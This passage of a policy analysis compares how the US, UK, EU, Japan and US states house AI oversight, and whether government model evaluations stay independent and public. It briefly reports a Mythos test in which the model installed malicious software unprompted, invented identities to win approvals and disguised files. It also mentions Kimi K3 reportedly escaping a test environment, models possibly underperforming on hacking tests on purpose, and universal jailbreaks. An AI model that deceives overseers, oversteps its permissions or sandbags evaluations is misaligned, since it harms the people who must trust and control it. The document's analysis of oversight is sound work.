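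Sacks probably had more influence on chips and state laws. He publicly attacked a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, and the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025. He also helped write the administration's AI plan that July, which listed more than 90 actions for agencies. He wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to drop a proposed ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court.

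Sacks was effective where the president could act alone, but much less so where the president needed Congress. His agenda also required fairly little work from the agencies. The Commerce Department can withdraw a rule with a short notice, whereas testing every new model takes staff, equipment and years of work. His record shows that an adviser without statutory authority or a budget can help remove oversight, but it provides little evidence about whether such an adviser could build it.

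#### His departure and after

Reuters reports that Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, but The Verge wrote that he was "pushed out". The time limit on that status applies to any 12-month period, so it could explain why he had to stop in March but not why he didn't return later in the year. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

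Within about two months, the White House was considering a formal government review of new models. The Verge counted his departure among the reasons, but the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos probably mattered more. Even an adviser who opposed regulation would have had to tell the president what to do about a model that could break into government networks.

Sacks kept his access to the White House. He co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and said the role would let him advise on more than AI. WKNO reports that in September he supported the idea of a slowdown and told AI leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The council's study for Jay Clayton's task force also gives him some influence.

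### Biden's special adviser

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who studied AI and national security, became Biden's special adviser on AI in 2023. He was on the White House staff and, like Sacks, had no statutory authority or budget to direct other agencies. He was much less famous than Sacks and shared the work with more senior officials, including the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed.

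Their main product was Biden's executive order of October 2023. It used emergency powers over industry to make developers report on their largest models, and it gave agencies more than 100 tasks, most due within a year. By the White House's own later assessment, the agencies completed every task on time. Many of the tasks were reports or guidelines, but this is still a big improvement on what the Stanford researchers had found a year earlier.

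Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the AI Safety Institute survived and became CAISI. By then it had its own staff and agreements with developers, which the new administration would have lost by abolishing it. Sacks's policies were also easy to reverse. Trump's June 2026 order brought back a version of the government testing that his administration had criticised.

### Seven roles compared

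The scores below are subjective judgments about each official's powers and situation. A "strong" score for budgets would mean the official could set other agencies' spending.

| Role | Legal basis | Power over budgets | Deadline | President's attention | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 council chair, 1998–2000 | Partial: executive order | Partial: OMB controlled the emergency money | Strong | Strong | 99.9% of critical federal systems ready |
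| Drug-policy director, since 1988 | Strong | Partial: certifies requests | Weak | Varied | Moved some money; wider influence unclear |
| Chief Technology Officer, since 2009 | Partial: no statute until 2017 | Weak | Weak, except for HealthCare.gov | Varied | Helped repair HealthCare.gov |
| National AI Initiative Office, since 2021 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Supported plans that others carried out |
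| National Cyber Director, since 2021 | Strong | Partial: reviews requests | Partial: dates in its own plan | Partial | Agencies finished most early tasks on time |
| Ben Buchanan, 2023–25 | Weak | Weak | Partial: dates in the 2023 order | Strong | Agencies reported finishing their tasks; order revoked |
| David Sacks, 2025–26 | Weak | Weak | Partial: 180 days for the AI plan | Strong | Helped loosen federal rules; partly reversed in 2026 |

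Quick results are more consistently associated with the president's attention than with a statute. The three roles with the strongest legal basis produced less visible change than Koskinen, Buchanan and Sacks, who relied on presidential backing. Deadlines also seem to help, especially when a named agency is responsible for each task. A statute mainly helps an office survive when the president loses interest, though the drug office's missing strategies show that an office can survive without doing much.

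None of the seven could set other agencies' budgets, so the table can't show what a coordinator with that power would achieve. The closest case is the drug office, which got more money from Defense only by appealing to the people who had that power.

Seven cases are very few for judging four features, particularly when several features change together. Koskinen's is the only case with a deadline that nobody could move, and it is also the clearest success, so the argument for deadlines depends heavily on it. Presidential attention is also easy to notice after a success and overlook after a failure. A better study would score each president's attention from diaries and meeting records before looking at the results.

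### Judged by other people's work

Coordinators can reasonably complain that people judge them on results that other departments control. The public expects a drug czar to reduce overdoses, but other departments run the prisons, the border and most treatment programmes. When Koskinen became Y2K coordinator, he called it the "greatest bag holder job in the world". He expected everyone to blame him if the computers failed and to ask what the fuss had been about if they worked. People were indeed dismissing the problem by New Year's Day.

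A fairer test would be whether agencies did something they otherwise wouldn't have done. By that standard, the extra anti-drug money in the Defense budget was a small success, and the overdose deaths of 2021 don't prove that the drug office failed. Park likewise shouldn't be blamed for a website that another department built.

But this defence can excuse too much, because some coordinators did poorly at things they controlled. Sacco and Finklea report that the drug office ran its own advertising campaign for young people, and that several evaluations found no favourable effect on their behaviour or beliefs. Presidents also often choose to leave a czar without power, which gets them credit for acting and gives them someone else to blame later. If the job description specifies at the outset which departments owe the coordinator what, and by when, it is much easier to tell whether the official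 or the office is weak.

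## Where other governments and US states have put AI oversight

In July 2026 the British government moved its AI testers from a technology ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The European Union's AI regulator is part of the department that promotes digital industry. In 2025 Japan put one minister in charge of both AI and economic security. New York has chosen its financial regulator to house an AI office.

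| Body | Home | What it can compel | Who is over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Nothing | Ministers, and ultimately the prime minister |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Information, access for tests, changes to a model, withdrawal from sale | A commissioner, then the whole Commission |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | An agency under the economy ministry | Nothing | The economy ministry |
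| New York's AI office | Department of Financial Services | Disclosures from developers | The governor's appointee |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Governor's office | Incident reports | The governor |

### Britain's testers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI Systems*, the institute's researchers test models with many of the usual restrictions removed and pass the findings to the developers. The institute doesn't approve or ban models. Its stated mission is "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is much narrower than CAISI's duties.

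Like CAISI, UK AISI dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would stop working on bias. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also describes a new criminal-misuse team shared with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's laboratory. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director that September. UK AISI therefore had close partners in the security services but was still formally part of a science ministry.

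Andy Burnham broke up that ministry when he became prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for UK AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI across the civil service. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister is to pursue growth, prosperity and better public services. The move brings UK AISI closer to the prime minister, who makes the hardest decisions. But it also creates a conflict between testing AI and overseeing its use in government, because if UK AISI finds a serious flaw in a model that thousands of civil servants already use, the finding will embarrass its own department.

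Burnham moved the foreign-investment screening unit in the opposite direction, from the Cabinet Office to the new business and trade department. This separated Britain's AI testers from its closest equivalent to CFIUS, the American committee on foreign investment. The separation is incomplete because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both departments. He is also the first AI minister to attend cabinet.

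Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Matt Clifford, a former government adviser, called the decision to abolish the ministry "a big mistake". Losing staff harms an evaluator more than most public bodies, because an evaluator without legal powers has little to offer except its staff's skill.

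### Access that depends on Washington

UK AISI sees new models because developers agree to show them. In September 2026, two people, including a senior American official, told Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

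On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British officials had spent several weeks negotiating with the American government and the labs, partly at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland and partly at the United Nations.

It isn't clear how much access Britain had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. Narayan didn't list all the models the institute was now testing. He admitted that a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

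In May, supporters of UK AISI could cite Anthropic's willingness to share Mythos with it as evidence that companies trust a technical body. If Politico's report is right, by September that trust was not enough to secure access, because another government had a say in the decision. A British law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it would be much less useful if the White House wanted the model kept in the US and the developer was willing to delay its British release.

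### What the tests have found

The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of tests. Models could complete about half of the cybersecurity tasks that the testers considered suitable for an apprentice, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The testers also found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tried.

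The report gave some reason for optimism about safeguards. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. Two models are too few to establish a trend. Measurements like this can still help a government decide whether to demand better safeguards, because they show that a developer can build them.

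Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that, during a test, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software without being told to. It reportedly invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, researched its targets and rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. UK AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

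The institute removes many restrictions before testing, so the result shows more about what Mythos could do than about what an ordinary customer would encounter. But a tendency to deceive may have no quick fix, leaving an evaluator with no obvious next step. In October Narayan could only appeal to developers: "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

### Thirteen regulators or one

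Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work involves AI but no dedicated AI regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Successive governments have preferred this arrangement. In June, Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, opposed creating a single AI regulator (Hansard, 2026). He wanted the existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation.

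This approach makes good sense for particular uses of AI, because a regulator that already oversees a field knows how it works. A medicines regulator, for example, knows how hospitals work, while a new AI regulator would have to learn this. The approach makes less sense for a frontier model, which may reach hospitals, banks and schools in the same week. None of the 13 regulators can test such a model before release or block its release.

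The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, drew attention to this gap in September. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that nobody coordinates the regulators and that the law lets powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, wants the regulator to set policy and have "the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026).

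Unlike some other witnesses, the data-protection regulator did not think the law was inadequate. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But privacy already has an established regulator and a detailed statute, so this is weak evidence that existing law could deal with a model that hides malicious files.

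A more precise proposal came from a House of Commons committee on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out how the committee would divide the work:

- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept.
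- UK AISI would give them the technical evidence.
- A separate regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

This would separate the finding from the decision, which neither the American task force nor the Commerce Department has managed to do. It might also keep developers somewhat candid, though less so if every bad result went straight to the regulator. The committee presumably intends to send only the worst results there.

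The power to pause training would have the least effect. The largest developers are American, and although Google DeepMind is based in London, its parent company could move a sensitive training run elsewhere. The power over releases would be more useful because developers want to sell to British customers.

The government was due to reply formally to the human rights committee by 14 November but had not published a reply by 17 November. Sobel had already accused ministers of lacking urgency when he commented on the committee's report, according to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*. The government's most concrete plan is to amend a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute,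 which researches AI policy, who found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that developers should report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage risks. But he offered these safeguards as the basis for an international agreement. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wants it agreed at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. UK AISI is to draft technical standards for those talks. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now Britain has strengthened its evaluator's position and its coordinating office without creating a regulator.

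### The European Union's regulator inside a promoter

The EU's AI Office, which opened in 2024, has the legal powers that UK AISI lacks. It is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department. Some of the office's units enforce the rules on AI, while others fund AI research and encourage businesses to adopt AI. The conflict between regulating and promoting AI therefore exists within the office as well as in the wider department.

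The EU's AI Act gave the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office exercises most of them. A case could go through these steps:

1. The office asks the developer for documents or other information about the model.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the office needs to investigate a "systemic risk" (broadly, a danger large enough to affect the whole EU market), it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
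3. It can open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments.
4. If that fails, the Commission can require the developer to obey the Act or reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
5. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by formally warning the office about a model. The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such risks; the usual threshold in American bills is ten times higher. Developers must notify the Commission about these models but don't need its permission to release them.

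The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It may not cover a model that a lab uses only internally, and an internal research model was behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The British business committee wants its safeguards to apply during development partly for this reason.

#### The argument over independence

The AI Office is legally just a function of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. A commissioner deciding whether to withdraw an American model would know that doing so might cost European carmakers money. An independent agency would face less of this pressure.

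In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an AI office with its own legal personality and formal independence, but it would mostly have advised and coordinated national authorities. The final law created a less independent but much more powerful office.

Defenders of the arrangement also have a legal argument. Since the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's highest court has limited how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to separate agencies. The court has relaxed this rule, notably in a 2014 case about financial markets, but an agency that could ban a model because of an uncertain future risk would probably face a legal challenge. The Commission also has a long record of fining large companies under competition law, and courts can review its fines. In December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms, despite American objections. This suggests trade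 pressure doesn't always prevent enforcement, though withdrawing a widely used AI model would be a much bigger step than that fine.

The office's main product so far is a code of practice, published in July 2025, that tells developers how they can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds Meta anyway, so its refusal mostly means it has to show compliance another way. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

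### Japan's economic-security minister

Japan comes closest to putting AI under an economic-security office. When Sanae Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025, she made Kimi Onoda responsible for both economic security and AI strategy. The economic-security job includes protecting supply chains and screening equipment for critical infrastructure. In principle, one minister could weigh a model's dangers against Japan's need for the technology, as American supporters of an economic-security office recommend.

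In practice the arrangement is more like a coordinating office. Onoda's post was in the Cabinet Office, and she didn't run the economy ministry, which administers export controls. That ministry also oversees the agency that has housed Japan's AI Safety Institute since February 2024. The institute has published guides to evaluating models and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses), but it can't compel developers to use the guides.

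A law passed in May 2025 added an AI headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet. The headquarters adopted a national plan that December. The law lets the government investigate harm from AI and advise the companies concerned, but it sets no fines. In January 2026, after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, Onoda said that the government had asked X for improvements and might consider legal measures. She could speak publicly and make requests, which is roughly the power an American czar has.

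Japan doesn't test the strongest version of the economic-security argument, because the minister had no power to stop a release and the country has few frontier developers whose interests such a minister might be tempted to protect. Its arrangement is still worrying, because the economy ministry that oversees the AI testers also housed the nuclear safety agency before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. If Japan gives the AI institute power over releases, it will have to decide whether to move the institute out of the ministry first.

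### New York and California

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that will assess large frontier developers and report on them every year. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

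New York's financial regulator is better suited to overseeing AI than it sounds. The department has examiners, charges companies for the cost of supervising them and has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules on banks since 2017. It also has experience with an unfamiliar technology, as it has licensed cryptocurrency firms since 2015. None of this would help its staff tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the ability or because it deliberately underperformed. Under its founding law, the department must also foster the growth of New York's financial industry, but that is a smaller problem for AI oversight than a duty to promote AI would be.

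The penalty is the weaker part of the design. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6% of any such company's annual revenue. Bad publicity from the office's yearly report may deter them more.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, created no new AI regulator. Large developers must publish a safety framework and normally must report critical incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

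An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits by outside firms from 2030. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, which leaves much of the scrutiny to private watchdogs. In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them for that model. The public had to debate this from the framework's wording, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have examined the question before the release.

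### What a few years can show

UK AISI is three years old, the EU's enforcement powers are four months old and New York's law hasn't taken effect. None of these bodies has publicly forced a frontier model off the market or faced an inquiry after a disaster. They are also too new to show whether examiners grow lenient after ten years of contact with the same few companies.

The effect of an office's place in government is also hard to separate from the effects of other differences, such as UK AISI having a much larger budget than CAISI.

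The July reorganisation offers a slightly better comparison, because the same institute now has a different host. Researchers could check whether it publishes as often as before, how many of its staff leave and whether ministers cite its findings when they explain their decisions. But the dispute with Washington over access began within about two months of the move, so a fall in the number of published tests might have nothing to do with the Cabinet Office.

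Britain's experience in the autumn has already shown that a testing agreement can become uncertain within weeks when the developer is foreign, however good the testers are. The AI Act shows that legislators can specify in advance who may demand access, who may order a withdrawal and the penalty for refusing. Anthropic had none of that information when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

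## Whether government evaluations stay independent and public

A test of a frontier model matters most when its result is unwelcome. If CAISI found that a new American model could break into well-defended banks, the developer would probably still want to release it, and a White House committed to leading the world in AI might agree. Critics told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that officials could alter or mute such a finding. Defenders can reply that testers advise an elected government, which isn't obliged to publish all the advice it receives.

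Whether a finding survives depends on five checks:

1. **Who appoints and dismisses the head?** Someone who could lose the job over one report has a reason to soften it.
2. **Who chooses what to test?** An office can avoid bad news by not looking for it.
3. **Who controls access to the model?** A developer that can refuse the next test has some influence over this one.
4. **Who may edit the finding?** Changing "high risk" to "moderate risk" can matter more than suppressing a report.
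5. **Who decides on publication?** If nobody outside government sees the finding, nobody outside can ask why officials ignored it.

An evaluator can fail on a single check. Freedom to publish is worth little, for example, to a tester that no developer lets in.

### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

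*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account that it chose Fall while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked Burns but said the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with the company over military use of its models.

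Accounts of the White House's role and motive rely on unnamed sources, though more than one newspaper reported that the White House had asked Burns to leave. It is reasonable to hesitate over someone who has just left a company he would have to evaluate. But the usual remedy is to keep him away from that company's models, and CAISI kept a head of AI safety who came from OpenAI.

Commerce confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months, and an unnamed official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In April the department had called him "the next Director" without describing the appointment as temporary. NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason for his departure. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both men. That fits the reports about Burns, but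 Axios and MeriTalk both describe Fall's exit as a resignation.

Arvind Raman, who became director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still didn't have one on 8 November. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so he has limited time to defend an awkward finding and could lose his job as NIST director if he does.

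### What CAISI chose to test

Before the administration intervened, CAISI published evaluations such as the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's own figures suggested the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) concluded on 1 May that it was about eight months behind.

CAISI ran the model on cloud servers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to check that a faulty set-up wasn't holding the model back. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Two used non-public tasks, which made it much harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

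The choice of tests greatly affected how far V4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

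p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI reports a model's ability in points. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 400 points multiplies its odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

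The eight-month figure depends on which benchmarks CAISI used and on its decision to give each subject equal weight. V4's hacking score is estimated from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can make these criticisms because CAISI published its method. Although the administration promotes American AI, CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven tests where it compared costs.

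That finding was mildly unwelcome, but it concerned a foreign product. A bad result for an American model just before its release would be a harder test, and the public record contains few such results. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but it seems to have published only a few. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it released joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its main reports of 2026 concern Chinese models.

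Censorship results have also disappeared from the reports. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* listed censorship among the dangers. In an August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. He appears to be right, but the May report on V4 already had none, so the change came before the administration's June instruction to stop publishing. His letter doesn't establish whether CAISI stopped running these tests or withheld what it found.

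### The notice that disappeared

CAISI can download an open Chinese model without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American one. On 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the announcement, developers often hand over versions with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings.

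By 11 May, the Commerce Department's announcement had been taken down. Its link led to an error page and later to CAISI's website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately responded to a request for comment.

A month later, the Wall Street Journal gave an explanation in a report that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Unnamed sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the notice while they finished the executive order on frontier AI. This is plausible, since the order later gave other agencies the lead on model review, but it rests entirely on those sources.

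CAISI went on testing, so the removal doesn't seem to have cancelled the agreements. But it made it harder for outsiders to learn what the developers had agreed to provide, and so to notice if one of them later provided less.

### The June instruction

The same Wall Street Journal report, again citing unnamed people, says that about a week after Trump signed the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could continue its internal work. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together, but her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

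Some officials thought the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take control of model evaluation. OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI's role.

The first objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd. On 30 June he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His argument was mostly about competition. He said published tests help American developers improve their models and make businesses aware of security flaws in Chinese ones. He accepted that the NSA had an important role and wanted it to work with CAISI.

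The halt was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but includes a company valuation from 17 July, so at least part of it was written after the stated date. On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI released a joint report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and they updated the report on 12 August. Both reports include American models only for comparison.

The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have approved the two reports individually. Either way, publication depended on what officials would allow, and CAISI could release bad news about foreign companies more easily than about American ones.

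In their letter of 3 August, Senator Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues asked which agencies evaluated models and whether independent experts could take part. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 13 August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick until 1 September to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the missing notice and the blocked reports. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

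### A second line of command

Two former government officials said in the same Associated Press article that officials at CAISI had recently been told to answer informally to a White House office. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The article doesn't name the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI. The Information wrote in October about a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, which makes the claim more credible, although the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

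Editing is particularly hard to detect when the arrangement is informal. If a department formally reviews a draft, an inspector or a congressional committee can later demand the comments and earlier versions, but there may be no record if a White House aide phones to suggest milder wording.

There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House has changed a CAISI finding. But the dispute over Anthropic's Fable showed how hard that would be to discover, because outsiders still can't tell what CAISI thought of the model's safeguards.

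The new arrangement could also help. When CAISI reported through Commerce, its tests appear to have had little effect on the decision about Mythos and Fable. Testers who deal directly with the White House may get their results to the president's advisers sooner, and a written record of what they sent would address much of the worry about editing.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for withholding an evaluation is that attackers may learn from it what to do. If a report shows that one model writes much better exploits than its rivals, criminals learn which one to use, and a description of a successful jailbreak is close to a set of instructions. The problem is worse in biology, where testers who record exactly where a model corrected a mistake in a dangerous procedure have written down the correction.

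Secrecy also gives defenders time. If the NSA learns that a model can find a flaw in software used by hospitals, it can warn the software's maker and help prepare a fix before anyone else knows. A civilian testing unit has less access to intelligence about who might exploit the flaw. Developers may also hand over more sensitive versions of their models if they don't expect to read about every failure in the press.

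These are good reasons to withhold details, at least for a while, but the government could still disclose that it tested a model and what it generally concluded. Security researchers deal with a similar problem by delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

Delaying publication works less well in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software, and for open models, because old copies stay on people's computers after the developer releases a safer version. In these cases, a summary or redacted report is more suitable. For example, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but kept the questions secret.

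UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that cyber results can be both useful and public. It describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The report warns that the network had no active defenders. Banks can learn from it that a freely available model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network, and publishing it doesn't give criminals a working attack.

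Whoever writes a summary can leave out anything embarrassing. An official could claim that a paragraph would help terrorists when it would mainly lower a company's share price. As a safeguard, CAISI could write the public version and the NSA could remove only specified passages, with the full text going to the relevant committees of Congress. According to Budd's letter, the June order instead lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

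### The crash investigators

The United States already has a body, the National Transportation Safety Board, whose job is to publish findings that other agencies may dislike. The board began work in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, so an investigator who blamed a crash on lax regulation was criticising another part of the same department. Congress cut those ties in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that the board would have to criticise other agencies and could do so properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from them.

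The board does well on all five checks. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for fixed terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and the law allows dismissal only for specified failings. The board has a legal duty to investigate aviation accidents, so it can't skip an embarrassing one. It can demand records and examine wreckage without the owner's consent.

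Manufacturers and airlines help the National Transportation Safety Board gather facts in accident investigations because they know the aircraft best, but the board's own staff write the analysis. The companies can propose conclusions, which the board can reject. No other agency may require the board to get its testimony approved before Congress sees it. The board must publish its reports, and the Transportation Secretary must respond to its recommendations in writing within 90 days.

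CAISI could also copy how the law handles sensitive evidence. The board may not release a cockpit voice recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. Courts can't use the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies somewhat less reason to conceal what they know.

The National Transportation Safety Board's independence has limits. It didn't prevent the 1996 ValuJet crash, though it did make clear afterwards who had rejected the board's advice on cargo-hold fires. A protected term also doesn't guarantee that a member will complete it. Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

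The comparison works best for AI incidents. A similar board could have investigated the July breach by OpenAI's models, or the reported escape of Kimi K3 from a test environment in August. It would need a rule requiring developers to preserve their agents' logs, just as airlines must carry flight recorders, because the logs may be the only evidence an AI accident leaves.

Pre-release tests need to be faster than crash investigations, which often take a year or more. By then, a frontier model would have several successors. Crash investigators also study a public event that nobody can deny, while pre-release testers look for a danger that may never appear. Congress could still give CAISI's head and reports the same protections as the board's, without adopting the board's slow pace.

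### Evaluators the companies let in

Private evaluators might make up for weak government testing. Under the September accord, the companies agreed to use "independent auditors," according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also promoted outside evaluation firms, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants some evaluators to work inside the companies.

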